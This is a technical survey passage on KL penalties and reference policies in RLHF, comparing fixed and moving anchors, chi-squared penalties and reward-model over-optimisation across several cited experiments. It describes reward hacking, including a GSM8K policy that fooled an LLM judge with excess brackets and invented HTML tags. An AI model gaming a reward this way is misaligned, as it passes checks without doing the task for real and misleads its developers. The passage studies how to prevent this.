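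Both ranges are 2 in the example. At β = 4 the true reward rises from 0.28 to 0.33, and it could fall by at most 0.25 even if the proxy were as misleading as possible. At β = 1 the bound on the fall is 1. Once the divergence exceeds 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives no information, since total variation never exceeds 1. The guarantee therefore holds, but it is most useful when the anchor is so strong that training achieves little.

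A limit on each update restricts only how fast the policy changes. TRPO's limit of 0.01 nats allows a total variation distance of about 0.07 per update, and these distances can add up, so after 15 updates the limit no longer rules out any policy. One-step KL divergences are even less informative about the total change. Over forty exact updates with η = 0.1, they sum to only about 0.07 nats, but the final policy is 2.7 nats from π0 and has a true reward of −0.30. TRPO's guarantee that an update never lowers the expected reward applies to the reward it optimises, which here is the proxy.

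Slow updates give a developer time to react. The covariance formula implies that an exact update changes the expected true reward by at most GRη/4, which is 0.1 in the example with η = 0.1. A developer who measures the true reward every five updates can therefore lose at most 0.5 before noticing, and the actual loss is never more than about 0.25. Unlike the fixed anchor's protection, this one requires someone to measure the true reward.

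### When a small divergence allows a huge reward

The bound R/β is useless if R is enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the extreme case, where the proxy reward is unbounded and heavy-tailed under π0. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of the reward exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). With such a reward, the sum Z is infinite for every β, so there is no reward-tilted target.

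Their first theorem says that some distribution has a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as small as one likes. The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, and the KL cost is roughly

(c/t) log [(c/t) / P(reward > t)].

Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t. With t = 10,000, the new policy exceeds the threshold once in a thousand responses, which raises the average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the reward is normally distributed instead, the log of the probability ratio grows like t²/2, so the divergence increases with t rather than shrinking toward zero.

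Under a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalised objective therefore has no maximum for any β. Policies can score ever higher while staying almost identical to π0, apart from very rare responses that the reward model greatly overrates. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches the supervised model's, so training brings no improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They add that other policies also score highly, so the outcome of a real run depends on the training dynamics. The per-iteration penalty has the same weakness, because its first update from π0 is the fixed-anchor problem with 1/η in place of β.

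Light tails help a great deal if the errors are also independent of quality. Write r = g + e and suppose that the error e is independent of g under π0. Then exp(sr) splits into exp(sg) times exp(se), and the two stay independent at every tilt. The covariance of g and r is just the variance of g, so the true reward never falls. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can become arbitrarily high as β shrinks, if g has no upper limit. (The argument needs Z to be finite for every β, which is slightly more than their definition of a light tail ensures.)

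Selecting for high proxy reward can fail to improve true quality even when the proxy's errors are unbiased. In one example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has mean zero at every level of quality, but it is large for middling responses, with quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Selecting for an extremely high proxy reward therefore picks middling responses with large positive errors, and the average quality of the selected responses tends to zero, which was the average before selection.

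Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, including Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies in practice. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences that the model overrates. Using the best one for 1 per cent of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 but add 13 nats of KL divergence. Heavy tails therefore seem an unlikely explanation for the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence between error and quality instead. The running example has bounded rewards, which rule out heavy tails, and its error depends on quality because only the worst response is scored wrongly.

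Capping the reward removes heavy tails, and pass-or-fail rewards never have them. But a cap can introduce an error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Responses the reward model has hardly seen

Even with bounded rewards, a KL penalty may be too lenient towards responses that are rare under π0. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, consider a reward model fitted once to comparisons of responses from π0. Its average error on such responses may be small, but training moves the policy to other responses. Let ε² be the mean squared error under π0. The average absolute error under π weights each response's error by π/π0, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

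E_π|error| ≤ ε √(1 + χ²(π‖π0)),

where χ² is the average of (π/π0 − 1)² over responses from π0. The researchers prove a version of this for differences between rewards. In the running example ε is 0.3. At s = 4 the square root is 6.5, which allows an average error of 1.94, and the actual average is 1.93. The KL divergence there is only 2.7 nats, because it takes the logarithm of ratios that the χ² divergence squares.

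Their remedy is to penalise the χ² divergence directly. They keep a KL term as well, so that the optimum never gives a possible response zero probability, and maximise

E[r] − β [½χ²(π‖π0) + KL(π‖π0)].

At the optimum, π/π0 + log(π/π0) equals r/β minus a constant. When π/π0 is large, the logarithm is small by comparison, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to r/β instead of exponentially. Up to a constant factor, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely, whereas the KL penalty alone allows a factor of exp(R/β).

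The effect on the running example is large.

| β | C, KL only | True reward, KL only | C, with χ² | True reward, with χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | −0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | −0.997 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The same β means a stronger penalty when the χ² term is present, so it is fairer to compare the best results each penalty can give. The true reward never exceeds 0.50 with the KL alone, but it reaches about 0.79 with the χ² term, near β = 0.13. The added term lets B replace A almost completely before C becomes common, because B needs only a threefold increase while C would need a hundredfold one.

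Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses and n comparisons. A safe response has probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The remaining response also has reward 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the reward model may assign the higher reward to the wrong one. If it does, then for n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL target gives the bad rare response 96 per cent of its probability and has an expected reward of 0.02. The target with the χ² term gives that response 0.5 per cent and has an expected reward of 0.497, close to the 0.5 from always giving the safe response.

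In this example, a well-chosen coefficient recovers most of the loss, since the KL target earns 0.47 with β = 0.145. The researchers use a more elaborate construction to support the claim that no coefficient works. Their general theorem concerns χPO, a method that trains directly on comparisons and builds in the χ² term. The number of comparisons χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, not every policy the model might adopt. The bound also contains a factor that is exponential in the reward range, which they attribute to the standard model of human comparisons.

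Laidlaw and colleagues reach the χ² divergence by another route. Let ρ be the correlation of r and g under π0, and σ_r and σ_g their standard deviations. For a single prompt, their kind of guarantee takes the form

E_π[g] − E_0[g] ≥ (σ_g / ρσ_r) × ( E_π[r] − E_0[r] − σ_r √(1−ρ²) √χ²(π‖π0) ).

A policy that makes the right side positive must beat π0 on the true reward. In the running example, the inequality guarantees a true reward of at least 0.41 at s = 1 and 0.45 at s = 2, and the actual values are 0.46 and 0.47. The coefficient σ_r√(1−ρ²) is larger when the proxy is less reliable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses this coefficient as the starting point for its own method.

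Setting the penalty still requires an estimate of ρ, and a sample of A and B responses with no C would show a perfect correlation and set the penalty to zero. In tasks with several decisions, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there, because small changes in individual actions can lead to very different situations. They report that in four realistic environments, including one with language models, χ² penalties were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL penalties and often gave a higher true reward.

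The χ² term restrains rare good responses as strongly as rare bad ones. If C were a correct solution that the supervised model seldom finds, the cap would slow its discovery. The choice of reference matters as much as it does for the KL. Xu and colleagues found a χ² penalty implicit in the mean-baseline loss, but they measure it from the previous policy. Capping the ratio in each update leaves the total unlimited, because the ratios compound over many updates.

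### Retraining the reward model during the run

All these bounds assume a fixed reward model. Suppose instead that developers retrain it before every update, and that the reward in round i is

r_i = g + b + e_i,

where b is an error common to all the models and e_i is a new, independent error with mean zero. With only the per-iteration penalty, the policy after k exact updates is

π_k ∝ π0 exp( ηk [g + b + (e_1 + … + e_k)/k] ).

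Only the average of the independent errors matters, and it shrinks as 1/√k, while the shared error stays at full size. For example, over 100 updates with η = 0.1, independent errors of standard deviation 1 together shift a response's log-probability, before normalisation, by about 1, while a shared error of 1 shifts it by 10. A policy trained only on the latest reward model, with a fixed anchor and β = 0.1, has the same tilt but would multiply that one model's independent error by 10.

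The averaging result of Vieillard and colleagues for tasks with several decisions covers errors in the learner's value estimates when the reward is correct. Their bound grows only linearly with the length of the task. Developers using a fixed anchor can get the same benefit by averaging the reward models or fitting one model to all the comparisons collected so far.

Errors in successive rounds are probably not independent. *StaQ* (2025) notes that in deep reinforcement learning each iteration usually starts from the previous iteration's network, and successive datasets overlap, so the errors are correlated. In the simple environments where it measured them, the averaged error still fell below the latest error as training went on. Successive reward models may also share labellers, guidelines and old comparisons. If the errors of any two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, averaging can never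 reduce their standard deviation by more than 29 per cent. The remaining error acts like b, and every update adds it to the log-probabilities again.

Retraining can also remove an error instead of averaging it. A reward model is reliable near the policy whose responses it was trained on, so it can stay accurate if the policy moves slowly and new comparisons come from its current responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound makes this precise because it holds for whichever policy generated the data. In the running example with η = 0.1, the first update increases the bound on the average error by only about 0.1 per cent. Retraining after every ten updates would keep the increase between retrainings below 20 per cent through s = 4, whereas without retraining the bound would grow to 6.5 times its initial value. This is the strongest argument for a moving reference under a flawed reward, but it requires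 collecting new comparisons.

It also works only after C has become common. At the start, C makes up 1 per cent of responses, and the labellers may never see it. By s = 2 it makes up 16 per cent, which is plenty of evidence, but the policy is already past its peak. Labellers who are fooled by C will keep rewarding it however often they see it.

Slow change may not be the most efficient way to find such errors. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, fully optimise the policy for the current proxy in each round, so that it exploits any flaw in the proxy. People then compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the method fits a correction to the proxy using all the comparisons so far. When the original proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the correction tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour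 rather than raise that of the better one. In the running example, the policy would collapse onto C, people would compare C with ordinary responses from π0, and the correction would lower C's reward. On simulated reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

That approach suits a policy that can restart whenever the reward is corrected. With only a per-iteration penalty, a run that had reached s = 10 before the correction would need 34 more updates at η = 0.1 for B to catch up with C, even if the new reward were perfect.

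## Experiments comparing fixed and moving references

In theory, the choice of reference should not affect how much true reward a policy earns at a given divergence from π0, because exact updates with either penalty stay on the same curve of tilted policies. But several experiments have found better results with a moving reference, and a few have found worse results. These differences must come from inexact training, or from comparisons that changed something besides the reference.

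### The fixed penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements, in 2022. Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies with PPO and plotted the gold reward against d = √KL(π‖π0). With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, one formula fitted the curves:

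gold reward = d (a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals bd, and then falls. The size of the reward model hardly affected a, but larger reward models had a smaller b, so the peak is higher and further from π0.

Most of these runs had no penalty toward π0. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several values of β. The gold reward at a given divergence was the same for every β, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, as the exact theory predicts.

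The penalty also had the less expected effect of widening the gap between proxy and gold reward. At the same divergence, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward. The unpenalised runs must therefore have had less proxy reward than was possible at that divergence, because some of their divergence went into changes that did not raise it. The penalty apparently reduced such changes.

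Gao and colleagues did not know why PPO's implicit penalty toward a recent policy seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty toward the fixed supervised model. They warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters. All their runs used PPO and varied only the explicit penalty, so they could not measure the effect of the implicit one.

They also cautioned against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, since a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. A method that earns more gold reward at a given divergence may therefore be making fewer of these changes, rather than exploiting the proxy less.

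### Resetting the reference with a learned reward

Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, comparing a fixed reference with one that they replaced with the current policy every 200 gradient steps. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training the proxy, then evaluated the final policies against the dataset's reference summaries. Training used a version of GRPO with one gradient step per batch, which makes it REINFORCE with the average reward as a baseline. Clipping has no effect with only one step per batch, so the runs with a fixed reference had no penalty toward a recent policy.

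| Win rate against reference summaries | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets raised scores by 8 to 16 points on three of the models and made no real difference on the fourth, where the fixed reference already did very well.

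Resets could help simply by weakening the effective anchor, since k exact rounds divide the effective coefficient by k. For Pythia 1B, the researchers tried coefficients of 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and 0.03 to 0.08 without them. No fixed coefficient matched the gold reward that resets achieved at the same divergence. In one comparison, resets with β = 0.3 should have matched a fixed β of 0.06 after five rounds, or 1,000 steps. At 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

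The most informative control kept the reference at π0 but lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i. If every round converges, this schedule has the same optimum as resetting the reference every round. It did clearly better than a constant coefficient, but not as well as resetting the reference.

### What could make resets better than the matching schedule

If every round reaches its target exactly, the schedule and the resets should not only share an optimum but also follow nearly the same path to it. By the shortfall identity, the objective in round i is then a constant minus a multiple of KL(π‖π*), where π* is the shared target. The multiple is β with resets and β/i with the schedule, so the two gradients differ only in length, and Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels that difference.

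This equivalence fails when rounds don't fully converge, because resets carry each round's errors forward while the schedule keeps pulling the policy back toward π0. Ackermann and colleagues similarly suggest that resets keep the policy near a region found in the previous round where the reward model is good.

Another possible cause is the software's KL estimate. Ackermann and colleagues used the standard estimate from the TRL training library. GRPO's usual estimate has the correct average value, but its gradient is that of the KL with the reference first, as Zhang and Ba (2026) point out in *EMA Policy Gradient*. If the library used this estimate, the resets and the schedule did not share an optimum, because repeated steps with the reversed KL do not add up to one larger tilt. In the running example, two rounds with a coefficient of 1 would give A, B and C probabilities of 14, 18 and 68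 per cent, while a single problem with a coefficient of 0.5 would give 17, 14 and 68 per cent. The difference is small here, and it need not favour resets in general.

Ackermann and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of flat and sharp maxima. A maximum is sharp if a small change to the network's weights lowers the expected proxy reward a lot. Their argument has three steps:

1. Training that keeps the gradient small tends to find flat maxima.
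2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a proxy that scores two of them very differently must be wrong about at least one.

They also give a lower bound on the error. Suppose that similar responses never differ by more than 0.5 in true reward, but a tenth of the policy's response pairs are similar but differ by more than 2 in proxy reward. Then the proxy's average log loss when predicting preferences is at least 0.013 nats above the best possible.

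The proof assumes a policy that chooses points in a continuous space with Gaussian noise, and it requires a measure of distance between responses, which is hard to define for text. It also does not cover regions where the reward is flat but wrong. For example, a reward model that overrates all long answers by the same amount need not create a sharp maximum.

The measurements fit the explanation. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient norm and the reward both rose quickly after each reset. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the maximum and the proxy's prediction loss on the policy's current responses all fell. Longer rounds also gave a better trade-off between gold reward and divergence, although 400 steps per round took too much compute for regular use.

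The coverage theory gives a different reason for resets: a strong penalty makes each round's problem easier for gradient steps to solve. That should mean faster progress on the reward being optimised. In the direct comparison, the proxy rewards were similar but the gold rewards differed, so easier optimisation alone is not enough to explain the result.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The summarisation results do not include variation across random seeds, and with resets the 1B Pythia model scored higher than the 2.8B one, which suggests that tuning or chance accounts for some of the differences. Resets also need many gradient steps, because the gradient norm falls substantially only after the reward stops rising. All four models are small, and the largest gains were on the two smallest Pythia and Qwen models.

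### A second task and a more direct remedy

On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, resets had no consistent advantage. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training comparisons and judged the final responses. Ackermann and colleagues also tested gradient regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective and uses no KL penalty. The method estimates the effect of this term by moving the weights slightly along the gradient, computing the gradient again there and comparing the two gradients.

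| Win rate on AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.5B, first run | 1.5B, second run | 1.5B, third run | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 59.2% |

Resets beat the fixed reference in two of the five runs and lost in three. Each of the three 1.5B runs repeated the whole pipeline, including supervised training and the reward model, so the differences between them reflect more than random noise in reinforcement learning. Resets did best in the third 1.5B run, which had the most accurate reward model.

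The resets may not have had enough time to help. The 0.5B and 3B runs lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets if they occurred at the usual interval of 200 steps. For the 3B model, the lowest coefficient tried with resets was 0.2. Over two and a half rounds, this is equivalent to a fixed coefficient of 0.08, which is higher than the 0.05 included in the search for the fixed reference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about longer runs.

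Gradient regularisation beat the fixed reference in all five runs and beat resets in four. This supports the idea that avoiding sharp maxima helps, since the method targets them directly, but it does not show that resets work for the same reason. If they do, a moving reference is an indirect way to get a benefit that doesn't require a reference policy.

### Moving the reference when there is no reward model

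Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the reward-tilted target, rearranged to give the reward as β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant. For each comparison, let m be the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. DPO minimises the average of −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

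In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) studied a common failure of this method, in which training lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response and moves the lost probability to responses outside the data. They suspect that the shift becomes hard to reverse because the loss flattens as m grows. The factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which controls part of the loss's curvature, falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets m to zero for every pair and restores the curvature.

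Their method, Trust Region DPO, moves the reference in one of two ways. A hard update copies the current policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update sets the reference's weights at every step to α times the current policy's weights plus (1 − α) times the reference's previous weights. The researchers applied both updates to DPO and to two related methods with different losses, IPO and KTO.

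The first experiments used Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on dialogue and summarisation, with GPT-4 judging 500 responses per comparison. With τ = 512, hard updates won more comparisons than they lost against the fixed reference in 15 of 18 settings. In summarisation with DPO, for example, the moving reference won 49.4 per cent and lost 41.0 per cent with the 6.9B model, but won 42.0 per cent and lost 45.6 per cent with the 12B model. Soft updates with α = 0.6 won more than they lost in only 10 of 18 settings. At that value the reference trails a steadily moving policy by less than one step, so very little of the penalty remains.

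The gains in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for response length, were larger with Llama 3 8B, using τ = 32 and α = 0.8.

| Starting model and method | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Base, KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
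| Instruct, KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

The fixed-reference results come from an earlier paper. Gorbatovski and colleagues reproduced its set-up, so small differences in implementation could contribute to the improvements. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, the improvements were smaller, at most 5.4 points.

A weaker penalty also lets the policy move further, so the researchers varied β with Pythia 2.8B. At small divergences from the supervised model, response quality was similar with both kinds of reference. At larger divergences, quality fell with a fixed reference but held up better with a moving one. Peak quality was also higher with the moving reference, so lowering β alone did not match its effect. GPT-4 scored quality on only 150 provocative prompts, so the test covers a narrow range of behaviour.

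Ackermann and colleagues included Trust Region DPO in their summarisation tests and found almost no benefit. Its win rates were 0.4 and 1.4 points lower than ordinary DPO's on two of the four models, and 1.2 and 1.8 points higher on the other two. They suggest that resetting the reference helps GRPO by avoiding sharp maxima of the reward model, and DPO has no reward model. The explanation based on falling probabilities does not apply to GRPO, because that problem does not arise when the policy trains on its own fresh responses. If both groups are right, the same change to the reference solves different problems in the two methods.

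### Continuing from the last policy or starting again

When developers retrain the reward model, they can also decide whether to keep the current policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of training on AlpacaFarm. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared the answers, and a new reward model was trained on the comparisons. A 410-million-parameter policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps on the new reward.

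The researchers tried three starting points for each round. The first was the supervised model, with the KL penalty measured from it. The second was the previous round's final policy, which also became the new reference. The third was a mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights.

Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. It worked best when the reward model was trained on comparisons from all rounds so far. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

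Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while policies that restarted from the supervised model and sampled comparisons the same way improved every time. Policies with mixed weights improved steadily on average, but they did not match the restarted policies, and the worst runs did not recover.

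This result is only weak evidence against a moving reference, because the KL penalty hardly mattered in these experiments. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02. The experiments mainly compared starting points, which would not matter with a strong fixed anchor and enough training.

The result does illustrate how per-iteration updates preserve early errors, since a policy trained continuously across rounds keeps the effects of the first and least accurate reward model. Wolf and colleagues add that long training makes the policy's outputs less varied, which leaves it less able to change. Restarting discards the progress along with the errors, and they note that it limits the possible gains from further optimisation.

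The amount of data also matters. A reward model that used only the latest round had 1,000 comparisons, while one that used all four rounds had 4,000. Gao and colleagues found that, in their own set-up, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models made mixed weights more competitive, so the best starting point may depend on how accurate the rewards are.

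### Why some runs drop the fixed penalty

The case for a fixed anchor is weaker for the many tasks in mathematics and programming whose rewards a program can check. Several teams, including those behind DAPO and DeepCoder, removed it. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that a model learning to reason at length naturally moves far from its starting point, so penalising that movement holds it back. Ackermann and colleagues add that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, and they cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as models trained without it. They list Kimi K2 among the models that kept a KL penalty, although the method K2 builds on resets the penalty's reference model at each iteration.

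Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how much the source of the reward matters. One reward came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. The other replaced the correctness rule with a score from a small language model that was given the correct answer.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, model as judge |
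|---|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from rules, the fixed penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger model's. When the reward came from the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell almost to zero without a penalty. Models trained without one had learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty coefficient of 0.05 came from the earlier experiments without further tuning, so a weaker penalty might have lowered accuracy less with the rule-based reward.

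Even when rules reward every answer correctly, training can improve accuracy on easy questions while reducing it on hard ones. When a 1.5B model was trained on harder mathematics problems without regularisation, its accuracy on the hardest fifth of question categories fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent between steps 250 and 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent.

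Runs without a fixed anchor need some other source of stability. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), methods with no explicit regularisation depend on clipping, reward normalisation and dynamic sampling, which leaves out prompts that the model always or never solves. Clipping alone is not always enough. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline has no separate reference model but applies a KL penalty of 0.04 toward the policy that generated each batch. Without that penalty, training with sparse rewards collapsed and the error increased over time, even with clipping still in place. These were controlled tasks with models trained from scratch, so the result may not carry over to large pretrained models.

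### Moving references in long reasoning runs

Liu, Diao and colleagues kept a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, which helped to maintain variety in the model's responses. They argue that removing the penalty suits base models with no supervised fine-tuning, whereas they started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step. Training could still stall or become unstable, so they sometimes replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser's state. The survey describes this method as ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning).

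The training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs. The final model improved on the starting model by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from correct formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong tags even on easy puzzles.

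These totals do not measure the effect of resets, because between runs the team also added instruction-following data, penalised responses that failed to end, doubled the number of samples per prompt and lengthened the context. The first reset gives the closest comparison. When the team extended the first run without a reset, scores on competitive programming dropped sharply, but after a reset with the same settings, validation scores continued to rise. However, this reset changed both the reference and the optimiser.

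They attribute this to the KL term coming to dominate the loss as the policy moves away from the reference. This is surprising for such a small coefficient, since a divergence of 1,000 nats would lower the reward by only 0.1. The way the KL is estimated may be responsible. In the survey's formula, the penalty adds β(π_ref/π − 1) to each sampled token's weight in the gradient. If the policy samples a token that training has made a million times less likely than it is under the reference, this term is about 100. Advantages are typically around 1, so one such token could disrupt an update. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns every ratio to 1, which makes the term zero.

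Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually. Their reference is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, in which each update keeps a share m of the old average and adds a share 1 − m of the current weights. They analyse training over a period in which the reward gradient and the curvature of the KL hardly change. Let c be the learning rate times β times the curvature in some direction of the weights. Their equations imply that the policy eventually moves in that direction at

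(1 − m) / (1 − m + c)

times its unpenalised speed. A fixed anchor has m = 1, so the speed is zero and the policy comes to rest at a certain distance from the anchor. For any smaller m the policy keeps moving, and the penalty only slows it down. With m = 0.99 and c = 0.01, it moves at half speed.

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. Its average accuracy on seven datasets was 5.9 per cent before reinforcement learning, 31.2 per cent after GRPO with a fixed reference, and 34.8 per cent with the moving-average reference. On six sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3 per cent with GRPO and 52.8 per cent with the new method. The researchers still needed a small penalty, because training all the weights without one led to collapse.

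Changing how the KL was computed mattered more than changing the reference. The researchers kept the moving average as the reference, but calculated the KL exactly for the 32 most likely tokens instead of estimating it from the sampled token alone, and made the reference the first argument of the KL. Together, these changes raised accuracy on the search questions from 34.8 to 42.3 per cent. WARP, an older method that also uses a moving average but applies the penalty to whole responses, reached 10.6 per cent.

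The best moving average, with m = 0.99 and an update every 10 steps, was also very slow. If the policy moved steadily, the reference would trail it by about 1,000 steps. The soft updates in Trust Region DPO trail by less than one step. Although both references move, over a run of a few hundred steps the first would behave much like a fixed anchor and the second would impose almost no penalty.
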